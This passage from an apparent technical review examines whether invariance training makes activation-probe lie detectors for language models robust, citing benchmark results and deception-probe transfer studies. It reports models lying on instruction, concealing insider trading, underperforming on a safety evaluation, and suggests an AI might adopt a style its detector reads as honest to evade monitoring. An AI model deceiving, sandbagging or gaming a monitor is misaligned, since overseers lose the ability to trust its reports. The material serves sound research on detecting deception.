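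Sampling noise can also make the method fail. In a related example with three environments, shifting the match rates by at most half a percentage point left no useful predictor with zero penalty, so the exact version of the method always predicted zero. The method can tolerate such noise with a moderate λ, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings partly by its performance on the test environment. A developer could instead tune λ on a lie type left out of training, which leaves one fewer environment to train on.

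Alternatives to IRMv1 may do better. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares IRMv1 with one alternative, MRI-v1, on images of digits with misleading colours. In one version of the task, the best test loss was 0.29 for MRI-v1 and 0.47 for IRMv1, compared with 0.24 for an ideal reference.

### Probes that fit every training example

The failures so far occur even with unlimited data. Another arises when a detector has more dimensions than training examples and can fit its training set perfectly (interpolation). *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona et al., 2022) studied linear classifiers trained on two environments, with one stable signal and one shortcut hidden in high-dimensional noise. It proved that in some such settings, any learned classifier that separates the training data by more than a minimal margin almost certainly has a worst-case error of at least 50%. Another method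 can learn an accurate and nearly invariant classifier from the same data.

In these settings, the shortcut is sufficiently stronger than the stable signal, though the two can be similar in strength if one environment has far fewer examples. With so many dimensions, the noise in different examples points in nearly perpendicular directions, so a classifier has to give each example some weight of its own to get them all right. The weight on each example from the larger environment also adds a little of the shortcut to the classifier, and these contributions add up. Cancelling them would mean reducing the weight on examples the classifier needs to fit.

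A linear probe on 4,096 activations, with a constant term, can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, even a random one, unless their activation vectors happen to be affinely dependent. A few hundred instruction pairs are well within that limit.

Interpolation also makes the IRMv1 penalty ineffective. For a logistic probe, the penalty is the square of the average of s · (p − y), the score times the prediction error. If the probe gives every lie a score of 10 and every honest reply a score of −10, the average is about −0.0005 and the penalty is about 0.0000002, whichever features the probe used. In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, Wald and colleagues found that IRMv1, V-REx and group DRO beat ERM in low dimensions but lost their advantage as the number of dimensions grew.

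Their remedy is to impose invariance on held-out data, after reducing the problem to a few dimensions:

1. Split the data from each environment in half, and use the first half to fit one classifier per environment.
2. Treat the scores of these classifiers as the only features.
3. On the second half, choose how to weight the scores, requiring the average score of positive examples to be the same in every environment.

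Suppose the shortcut is half as strong in the second environment as in the first. Subtracting half of the first classifier from the second then cancels the shortcut and keeps half of the stable signal. For a lie detector with a dozen lie types, the final step would fit twelve weights instead of 4,096. Restricting a probe to a few directions in activation space serves the same purpose. The method still works only if the shortcut's strength differs between environments.

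### Limits on computation

Finding an invariant predictor can also be too slow in practice. Gu and colleagues' hardness result, which ruled out a fast general version of ICP's search, still holds when there is only one invariant solution. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even guarantee predictions close to an invariant solution in every case, however much data it has.

The proof turns logic puzzles into regression problems. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and seven combinations of values satisfy each condition. Gu and colleagues create one predictor for each combination, plus one extra, and design two environments so that any invariant set of predictors must include one combination per condition, none of which contradict each other. Finding such a set therefore solves the puzzle, and no known fast algorithm can solve all such puzzles.

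A faster method penalises each variable according to how much its best weight changes between environments. Checking the variables one at a time is enough if the stable variables are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, but individual activations are unlikely to meet that condition.

The difficulty remains for probes, which look for directions rather than individual variables. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed problems with a single stable direction and as few as two environments. An exhaustive search can find the direction from a reasonable number of examples, but a fast algorithm that did so would also solve another problem that they assume to be hard. Both hardness results concern the worst case, so they do not show that any real dataset of lies is this difficult. They do imply that a stable direction may still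 exist when IRMv1 fails.

### Sample size and diversity

Zhou and colleagues also calculated how much data invariance methods need when computing time is no obstacle. They measure the diversity of the environments by a number γ. When the environments differ only in the averages of the shortcut features, γ is the largest difference in any one of those averages. If the stable features span k of d dimensions, and the environments vary in enough directions, the number of examples required per environment is proportional to

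k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments. Well below this size, no method can reliably recover the stable features.

For one stable direction among 4,096 activations and a dozen lie types, the formula gives about 340 examples per type at γ = 1, about 1,400 at γ = 0.5 and 34,000 at γ = 0.1, each multiplied by an unknown constant. The total over all environments is |E| times the number per type. This total depends on γ but not on the number of environments, so splitting the same data into more environments that are just as similar doesn't help.

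In simulations with 20 features, four of them stable, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features correctly selected from 20% (chance level) to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples increased that share from 70% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking how widely each feature's correlation with the label varies across environments.

### Shortcuts that never vary

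Training data cannot reveal a shortcut that has the same relation to the label in every training environment, however large the sample. Zhou and colleagues prove this for a linear model, but the argument is general. Suppose a trace of intent and a style cue predict lying equally well in every training environment. After deployment, either one could stay reliable while the other's relation to lying reverses. The training data are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only those data must produce the same detector, which cannot have dropped the right feature for both.

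This applies to ICP, IRM, V-REx and anchor regression, and to group DRO when its groups are the environments. The instruction in instruction pairs is one such shortcut. Others could come from using one AI judge to label all the transcripts, or one fine-tuning recipe to make all the model organisms.

Developers who suspect a particular shortcut can create the missing variation themselves. Feder, Wald and colleagues did this for medical notes in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023), because a caregiver's writing style can become a shortcut for the diagnosis. They had a language model rewrite notes in the styles of other caregivers, then trained the classifier on all the versions, labelled with the original diagnosis. If the rewriting is accurate, style no longer predicts the diagnosis. For lies, developers could similarly rewrite deceptive and honest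 replies in each other's style, but a probe would then learn from activations on text that the monitored model did not write.

### Do activations cause the label?

ICP looks for causes of the label, but for deception the causal order depends on how researchers assign the label. If annotators judge a finished reply, the activations come first, because they produce the words that determine the label. In instruction pairs, the instruction sets the label before the activations occur. Activations at a follow-up question such as "Did you lie?" come after the lie, so they can be effects of it but not causes.

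The training data alone may not reveal whether the label causes the stable features or the features cause the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that either direction can produce the same data in their model.

A detector that predicts a label from its causes is not necessarily more accurate than one that doesn't. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) give an example in which ten variables determine the label, except for random flips in 20% of cases. A predictor that uses these causes is wrong 20% of the time in every environment. A second predictor uses only an effect of the label and is wrong 3% and 5% of the time in the two training environments and 4% of the time in the new one. It stays accurate because the process that produces the effect doesn't change. A third combines the causes with an unstable variable, and its error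 rises from 1% and 4% in training to 49% in the new environment. The second and third predictors both do well in training, so choosing between them requires an assumption about which processes will change.

If activations reflect deception, it is natural to assume that lying affects them in the same way in every environment, so that P(features | Y) is invariant. IRM instead requires the average of Y given the features to be invariant. The first assumption is plausible for one model lying about different subjects, but less so for two models trained separately, which may represent an intention to deceive in different ways.

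### Correcting for prevalence

Even if the trace is the same everywhere, the probability that a reply with this trace is a lie depends on how common lies are. Let π be the share of lies in the training data and z the detector's features. Bayes' rule gives

logit P(lie | z) = logit(π) + log [ p(z | lie) / p(z | honest) ]

where logit(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds of q. If lies and honest replies look the same as before but the share of lies changes to π′, only the first term on the right changes. The correct log-odds of every reply therefore shift by

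logit(π′) − logit(π)

The table applies this to a detector trained on half lies and half honest replies.

| Probability when 50% are lies | When 10% are | When 1% are | When 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

If one reply in a thousand is a lie, about nine in ten of the replies that the detector rates 99% likely to be deceptive are honest. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem in their model by assuming that the share of lies is the same in every environment.

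Developers can build the correction into training by adding logit(πₑ) to the score in each environment e, where πₑ is the share of lies in that environment. The probe then only has to learn the second term, which should be the same across environments, and IRM no longer treats a difference in prevalence as an unstable feature. Developers also keep all their data, which they may not if they balance the classes. When they deploy the probe, they add logit(π′) instead of logit(πₑ).

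The share of lies, π′, is usually unknown. When lies are rare, overestimating π′ by a factor of ten makes the log-odds too high by about 2.3. This error is the same for every reply, so it does not affect the ranking. Setting a threshold on raw scores, for example to flag 1% of honest replies, does not require an estimate of π′, but interpreting a score as a probability does.

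## Experiments comparing invariance training with ordinary training

Experiments comparing IRM with ordinary training (ERM) give conflicting results, depending on the kind of experiment. In some, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data and reverse it in the test data. IRM usually outperforms ERM on these tests, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points. In others, researchers gather data from several real sources, such as hospitals or wildlife cameras, then train on some sources and test on another. IRM rarely outperforms ERM on these tests and can do much worse.

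None of these experiments involved lies. But one group trained classifiers of the same form as a probe, and the reason for the conflict matters to anyone choosing training data for a lie detector.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known planted shortcut is the colour in Colored MNIST, a task from Arjovsky and colleagues' original paper on IRM. The classifier has to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes the set-up, in which a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that reads every shape perfectly is right 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

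If the two environments are equally large, colour predicts the correct label for 85% of the training images. When colour and shape point to different labels, colour is more likely to be right, so the most accurate rule for the training data ignores shape. That rule is right for 10% of the test images.

IRM's advantage over ERM shrinks when the task is easier. Zhou and colleagues ran a version in which a classifier trained on grey images reached 93%, compared with a ceiling of 75% in the original. With 2,000 training images, IRM scored 91% and ERM 90%. With 500, IRM scored 72% and ERM 69%, a gap hardly larger than the variation between runs.

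Colour in this task is also an unusually simple shortcut, because it takes only two values and the experimenters know exactly how its relation to the label changes. A style cue in a model's activations would probably be more diffuse.

### Planted shortcuts in text

The experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues is the closest to a lie detector. Their probe-like classifiers take as input 768 numbers per text, which are the averaged final activations of DistilBERT, a small language model with about 66 million parameters.

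The experiments used three tasks: judging whether readers had found a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Each training set had between 70,000 and about 101,000 texts, divided equally between two environments. Each task had three kinds of constructed shortcut, which differed in how they came to predict the label.

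In the simplest kind, researchers generate the shortcut from the label. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted an irrelevant word, such as "moon" or "sun" in the book reviews, before every common function word. The inserted word matched the label in 70% of texts in one environment, 90% in the other, and none of the test texts. They also made 20% of the training labels wrong, to make the text's real content a less reliable guide to the label.

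With confounding, a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word did not match the hidden variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other, and always in the test. A comparable case in lie detection would be a topic that makes lying more likely and also changes the style of the reply.

Selection bias creates a shortcut through the choice of examples, without inserting any words. For the plot descriptions, the shortcut was length. Long romances and short thrillers made up 70% of one training environment and 90% of the other, while the test set contained only short romances and long thrillers. For the book reviews, the shortcut was the star rating, because the training data favoured positive helpful reviews and negative unhelpful ones.

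The table gives accuracy in percent, first on validation data like the training data and then on the reversed test.

| Shortcut | Task | ERM, familiar data | IRM, familiar data | ERM, reversed test | IRM, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Book reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label-generated | News topics | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label-generated | Film genres | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
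| Confounding | Book reviews | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounding | News topics | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Confounding | Film genres | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection bias | Book reviews | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection bias | News topics | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection bias | Film genres | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM scored higher than ERM on all nine reversed tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lower in all nine comparisons on familiar data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. ERM scored 11.7% on the book reviews, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so its classifier was mostly following the inserted word.

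IRM's advantage depended on how much the shortcut's strength differed between the two training environments. Even a small difference was often enough for IRM to begin discarding the shortcut, and its accuracy on the reversed test tended to rise as the difference grew.

How reliably the text predicted the label also mattered. In a search over several shortcut strengths, Grunenwald and colleagues varied the share of wrong training labels. On the news task with inserted words, ERM averaged 80.7% with no wrong labels, compared with 73.3% for IRM at the penalty weight they later adopted. With 25% wrong labels, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM scored 80.5%. On this task, therefore, ERM relied heavily on the shortcut only when the text was a poor guide to the label. On the book reviews, however, IRM was already far ahead with no wrong labels, by 67.6% to 41.2%. A deception probe should likewise rely more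 on shortcuts if it can detect only a weak signal of intent to deceive, or if annotators mislabel many replies.

The results for confounding are less secure than the others. In the same search, ERM beat IRM under confounding on all three tasks and at every level of label noise, by 2.3 to 5.4 points at the adopted penalty weight. This conflicts with the table above and the statement with it that every version of IRM beat ERM. The search averaged over several shortcut strengths, but that alone doesn't explain the reversal.

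Grunenwald and colleagues also chose the penalty weight by its accuracy on reversed data, which a developer would not have. This probably inflates IRM's results somewhat, but it can't account for gains of 50 points. With inserted words and 20% wrong labels, IRM beat ERM by more than 30 points on all three tasks at every penalty weight they tried, from 50 to 125.

### Gender in biographies and actors in reviews

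Two further experiments used shortcuts closer to those in ordinary text. In the first, Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers on short biographies to distinguish one typically male profession from one typically female one, such as physician and nurse. The classifiers could infer gender from names and pronouns but did not receive it as a separate input. In one training environment, 99% of people had the typical gender for their profession, and in the other 80% did. Everyone in the test set had the less typical gender for theirs. The experimenters again made some training labels wrong, this time 25%, because the vocabulary of a profession would otherwise have been a much stronger clue than gender.

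Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM. IRM helped most when the professions had similar biographies. It raised accuracy from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five most similar pairs, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five least similar. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to only 47.1%, which is slightly worse than guessing. For DJs and paralegals, the average gain was 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 13.2 over three runs, so it may be noise.

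In the actor experiment, the task was to judge whether a film review was positive. Grunenwald and colleagues edited 5% of the training reviews so that Morgan Freeman's name tended to appear in positive ones and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. The name matched the label in all of the edited reviews in one environment and 85% in the other. Unlike "moon" and "sun", these names may already have associations from the language model's original training.

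They then tested each review unedited, with the actor who matched its label and with the actor who contradicted it.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, penalty weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No actor added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Actor matches the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Actor contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM's accuracy varied much less with the actor than ERM's, but its overall test accuracy was lower (70.4% compared with 73.9%). A penalty weight of 10 gave the best overall accuracy, 74.5%, but removed much less of the shortcut than the heavier penalty did. With a weight of 10, a contradictory actor still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points relative to an unedited review, compared with 18.6 points for ERM and 4.9 for the heavier penalty.

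The 4.9-point figure makes the heavy penalty look more successful than it was, because it averages two opposite errors. Adding Morgan Freeman to negative reviews lowered accuracy by 14.8 points. Adding Adam Sandler to positive reviews raised accuracy by 5.1 points, which means the classifier had learned to treat Sandler's name as a weak sign of a positive review. A developer who suppresses a style cue in a lie detector should therefore check the effect on lies and honest replies separately.

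The useful penalty weight also varied widely. Grunenwald and colleagues used 100 for the nine main tests and 1,000 for the biographies, while 10 gave the best overall accuracy with the actors. When they put actors in 25% of the training reviews, a weight of 50 gave an overall accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 71.7% for ERM, and reduced the average drop caused by a contradictory actor from 29.1 points to 11.5.

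Grunenwald and colleagues list several limits. Inserted words are a controlled stand-in for shortcuts that arise naturally through style or word choice. The language model stayed frozen, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning, where more adjustable weights could satisfy the penalty without producing the intended invariance. IRM's original guarantees concern regression more than classification. They did not compare IRM with group DRO or with methods that give more weight to examples an initial model gets wrong. They also kept the class proportions constant, so they did not test how IRM handles a change in prevalence.

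These experiments resemble probe training in that the model is frozen, but they used far more data. The main tests had at least 90 training examples for each of the linear layer's 768 inputs, too many for the layer to fit every wrong label. It therefore could not reach the perfect fit that makes the IRMv1 penalty ineffective for probes trained on few examples. The experiments also measured only accuracy, so it remains unknown how much a loss of 2.2 to 11.7 points on familiar data would reduce the share of lies caught at a 1% false positive rate.

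### Natural shifts in images

The standard comparison for natural shifts is DomainBed, from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). It compared nine algorithms under the same conditions on seven datasets, each with several domains (the paper's word for environments). Carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best alternatives across all the datasets.

A typical test leaves one domain out of training. The PACS dataset, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A classifier trains on three styles and is tested on objects in the fourth. The dataset score is the average over all four choices of test style.

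*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* includes more recent figures for four of the datasets. The first three rows below use the same image network, and the last row is ERM with a different network. Fishr is a later method in the same family as IRM. All numbers are percent accuracy on the domain left out of training.

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
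|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 59.8 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 58.2 | 38.7 | 30.6 | 52.2 |
| Fishr | 85.5 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 60.8 |
| ERM, different network | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 61.9 |

IRM scored lower than ERM on all four datasets, by 2.7 to 11.0 points. On PACS, the gap came mostly from sketches, where IRM scored 71.1% and ERM 77.1%, while on photographs the two were practically equal. Fishr, another invariance method, scored slightly higher than ERM on average. But changing the network raised ERM's average by 2.1 points, twice Fishr's gain, though it lowered accuracy on TerraIncognita's wildlife images.

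The type of shift may explain part of this. A sketch of a dog still has the label "dog", and when a style includes every kind of object, it is a poor predictor of which one a picture shows. The shift is therefore mainly a change in inputs, and IRM has little advantage over ERM for that kind of shift.

WILDS, a benchmark that Koh and colleagues released in 2021, contains naturally occurring shifts in images, text and other data. In one of its tasks, a model trains on photographs from cameras at 243 locations and must then identify animals in photographs from other locations. Koh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for IRM over ordinary training (ERM). *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) also reports that most existing methods do about as well as ERM on WILDS, although its own method beat ERM on almost all the datasets tested.

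### Natural shifts in language and in records about people

In 2021 Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on natural language inference, where a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM had limited benefits when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when the experimenters constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was. The task was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how they had divided the data.

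The benefits of Peyrard and colleagues' invariant language models were also clearer in controlled experiments on removing a bias than in training on broad collections of different texts.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) selected probable causes of the outcome by hand instead of using an algorithm to find stable features. They then tested whether a model that used only those causes generalized better. Their 16 prediction tasks used records about people, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

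To predict diabetes, for example, they picked four of the 25 available features as almost certain causes, including education and former smoking. A broader set, with 17 features in total, also included some, such as obesity and exercise, that can affect diabetes but can also change because of it. Six others, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects. They then trained many kinds of model on each set and tested them on a group of people left out of training.

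In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were the most accurate on both familiar and new domains, within the margin of error. Models using the broader set of possible causes did at least as well as those using the narrow set. Restricting models to possible causes did not reduce the drop in accuracy from familiar to new domains. In seven tasks, models restricted to the most certain causes did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

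In all five tasks that had effects of the outcome as features, adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain, although in two of these tasks the effects alone performed extremely badly there. The same could hold for a lie detector that reads activations at a follow-up question.

Eight tasks had enough training domains to test IRM and similar methods, including V-REx. These methods never beat ordinary models trained on the broader set of possible causes. ICP returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

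They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task to see whether any did significantly better than the full set. Some did on only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so a cause can have an unstable relation to the outcome.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the study did not check whether the selected causes had a stable relation to the outcome. Several of the causes were unstable, and some of the other features were stable, so leaving those features out could only remove useful information. On this reading, the results show that the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these datasets, but not what happens when the assumptions hold.

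Nastl and Hardt state that their findings do not contradict the theory. In their simulations, causal features became the best choice only after a strong shift. They say it is up to supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where the methods succeed, and they mention candidates, including the wildlife images of TerraIncognita and predictions of deaths from pneumonia outside the hospital.

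The dispute matters less for IRM than it may seem, because IRM can use stable effects as well as causes. But IRM's failure on the eight tasks is separate evidence, because IRM was free to choose its features on those tasks.

### Choosing settings without target data

Every method has settings that someone must choose, such as the penalty weight and when to stop training. Machine learning researchers usually pick the settings that work best on held-out validation data, but this is difficult when the data that matter come from an environment nobody has sampled. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and DomainBed compares three such rules.

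The easiest way to choose between models is to test them on examples held out from each training environment. The figures in the DomainBed table above use this rule, with a fifth of each training domain held out. But the rule favours models that rely on shortcuts, because the shortcuts still work on the held-out examples. In Grunenwald and colleagues' nine main tests, a developer who used it to choose between ERM and IRM would have picked ERM every time, then lost up to 58.1 points when the shortcut reversed.

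Holding out a whole environment is closer to the real problem, but it would also fail in Colored MNIST. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, while shape agrees in only 75%, so a classifier that relies on colour will look better whichever environment the developer holds out. With only two environments, holding one out also leaves IRM with no second environment to compare against.

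Tuning on data from the target environment avoids both problems but reveals information about the shift that the test is meant to withhold. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), for example, took its validation data for Colored MNIST from the test set. It used separate images for tuning and for the final score, but the tuning still reveals that the link between colour and label reverses. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) identifies a less obvious leak from pretraining. Many image classifiers start from a network trained on a large collection of other pictures, and the usual definition of the task doesn't specify whether those pictures may resemble the supposedly unseen domain. The same question arises for language models, which are also pretrained on large collections of data.

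These choices explain some of the disagreement between the two designs. Experiments with planted shortcuts have often used reversed data for tuning, while comparisons of natural shifts usually have not. These choices can't explain all of the disagreement, because the results with inserted words did not depend closely on the penalty weight.

### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts

Another explanation is that the natural benchmarks contain no shift that invariance could help with. On many of them, models that do better on familiar data generally do better on new data too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern would break if shortcuts did serious harm in the new data, because some models would gain on familiar data by using them and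 then lose on the new data. They conclude that the benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test for, so ERM's success on them does not show that it is robust to shortcuts.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem using a classifier that has seen cows mainly on grass and camels mainly on sand, and may take any animal on grass for a cow. This shortcut still works on test images of cows from another country if those cows also stand on grass. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024), argues that a benchmark is useful only if the shortcut's relation to the label reverses in the new data, or the shortcut at least becomes a much weaker signal relative to noise.

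Averages can also hide harm from spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test data of widely used benchmarks and found coherent groups of examples where the pattern breaks down. A classifier can therefore look robust overall but fail on a recognisable subset, and a lie detector could fail in this way on one kind of lie.

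The argument about benchmarks is a convincing explanation of ERM's success but a weaker defence of IRM. On a benchmark without harmful shortcuts, IRM should tie with ERM or lose slightly by discarding features that still work. Its loss of 8 to 11 points on three of four DomainBed datasets suggests that it also discarded features it needed, or that the penalty made training harder. IRM might not win on a better benchmark either, because it can fail even when a shortcut reverses.

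It is also possible that the benchmarks are realistic and harmful reversals are uncommon in practice. For lie detection, at least, researchers have already found reversals, in Jayabahu's test with allies and rivals and in Al Zami and colleagues' test on honest denials of knowledge. Neither test shows how often reversals would occur in ordinary use, but a detector that fails this way only occasionally could still miss the kind of deception its developers most want to catch.

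### When dropping a shortcut pays

The benefit of using IRM to remove a shortcut depends on how reliable the shortcut will be after deployment. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses shape is right 75% of the time, and one that uses colour is right whenever colour matches the label. If colour matches 80% of the time in a new environment, switching from colour to shape lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points. If it matches 70% of the time, switching raises accuracy by 5 points, and if it matches 10% of the time, as in the actual test, switching raises accuracy by 65 points.

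The actor experiment allows the same calculation with measured accuracies. Suppose every review mentions one of the two actors, and let q be the share in which the actor contradicts the label. ERM's accuracy is then

0.870 · (1 − q) + 0.574 · q

and that of IRM with the heavier penalty is

0.726 · (1 − q) + 0.671 · q

IRM and ERM are equally accurate when q is about 0.6, so IRM is the better choice only if the actor misleads in more than 60% of these reviews. Including reviews without either actor raises that threshold, since ERM is 4.3 points more accurate on them. The same two classifiers can therefore give opposite results: IRM will clearly do better in an experiment that reverses the shortcut, but will probably do worse on a sample of ordinary reviews.

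However, average accuracy may be the wrong measure for a monitor. An AI system that could choose its style might adopt one that the detector associates with honesty, so its deceptive replies would be concentrated where the detector's reliance on style fails. A developer worried about that case could reasonably accept losing a few points of accuracy elsewhere.

### Environments that expose the shortcut

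IRM can make this trade only if the training data show which features are unstable. A variation on Colored MNIST in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows that the choice of training environments matters. In the test environment, colour again matched the label 10% of the time. Adding a training environment with a 70% match left the baseline algorithms far worse in that test environment than elsewhere. Adding one with a 20% match brought their worst results much closer to their typical ones.

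The averages suggest why. If three training environments of equal size have match rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, colour is right 80% of the time overall, which is more often than shape. With rates of 90%, 80% and 20%, colour is right only 63% of the time, so shape is the better guide even for ERM. One environment in which the shortcut reverses can therefore provide much of the benefit that the IRM penalty was meant to provide. It also makes settings easier to choose, since a developer can hold that environment out and see which classifiers fail on it.

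Adding environments can improve the results of invariance training up to a point and then make them worse. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* reports an experiment with coloured digits at different angles, in which the number of environments grew from 3 to 17 while the total amount of training data stayed fixed. The classifiers used CORAL, which makes the statistics of the features match across environments. With 3 environments, they did no better than guessing. The version with the weakest matching penalty reached 72.0% with 9 environments but fell to 69.4% with 17. The version with the strongest penalty peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8% with 17. Performance declined because the demand for a match across all the environments began to remove useful information as well.

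Developers who suspect that a lie detector relies on a cue such as short replies would therefore need a dataset in which the lies are longer, or in which length is unrelated to lying. ERM on the pooled data is then the natural baseline, and IRM is worth using only if it does better in an environment that neither method was trained on.

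## Tests on new kinds of lie and new prompts

Researchers have run similar experiments on lie detectors, training a detector on some of a model's lies and testing it on others. Nearly all of these detectors were trained in the ordinary way (ERM), so the results show how large a problem invariance training would have to solve.

### Early success and false alarms

One of the most encouraging early results comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on two simple kinds of data: instruction pairs and replies to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chats, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive replies, though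 this figure predates a correction to the threshold by Cooney and colleagues.

The ordinary chats had nothing to do with deception, so the 1% rate is weak evidence of how often the probe would flag honest replies in situations that invite a lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe in the same way for Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, and found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag true answers when the role calls for a lie.

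Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves considered their probes promising but not yet good enough for a robust defence against deception.

### From instructed lies to other lies

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on several kinds of lie. Existing detectors systematically failed on some kinds, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho used Liars' Bench in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) to measure how well detection transfers from one kind of lie to another.

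They worked with four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters and trained separate detectors for each. The detectors were small neural networks that received the text of a question and reply, a summary of the probabilities the model had given to its words, and activations from up to six layers. In the training data, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had orders to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The detectors then met three other kinds of lie:

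- The model denies knowing the answer to a question after the user states a harmful purpose.
- Under similar pressure, the model picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions.
- In a "convincing game", the model claims the opposite of what it has consistently said about itself.

With all available data and layers, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the familiar kind of lie and 0.67 on the other kinds. They did worst on the changed answers, with 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. For Llama's detector, AUROC fell least on the convincing game, by 0.18. That game's system prompts can also tell the model to lie, so a detector would still benefit from picking up a trace of the instruction.

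More training data sometimes made transfer worse. For detectors with access to activations, AUROC on new kinds of lie held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined, while AUROC on the kind used in training kept rising. The average drop in AUROC was small, between 0.015 and 0.028 depending on the layers used, and in two cases more data helped. Detectors that used only text and word probabilities showed no comparable decline. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra examples made the detectors fit one type of lie more closely.

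The direction of transfer also matters. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) built two datasets for Llama 3.1 70B. One used system prompts with instructions to be honest or to deceive. The other used system prompts that only described a situation with an incentive to deceive, and an AI judge labelled the replies honest or deceptive.

| Training lies | Test lies | AUROC |
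|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The last figure may be slightly too high, because Luikham reports the result for the choice of tokens that worked best. Still, it is well above what Goyal and colleagues found, so a probe trained on instructed lies can partly generalise to uninstructed ones.

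The probes did much worse when they also had to tell fabrication from omission. After training on instructed lies, they correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 99.5% of honest replies. When trained on spontaneous lies and tested on instructed ones, they classified at least 92% of each class correctly.

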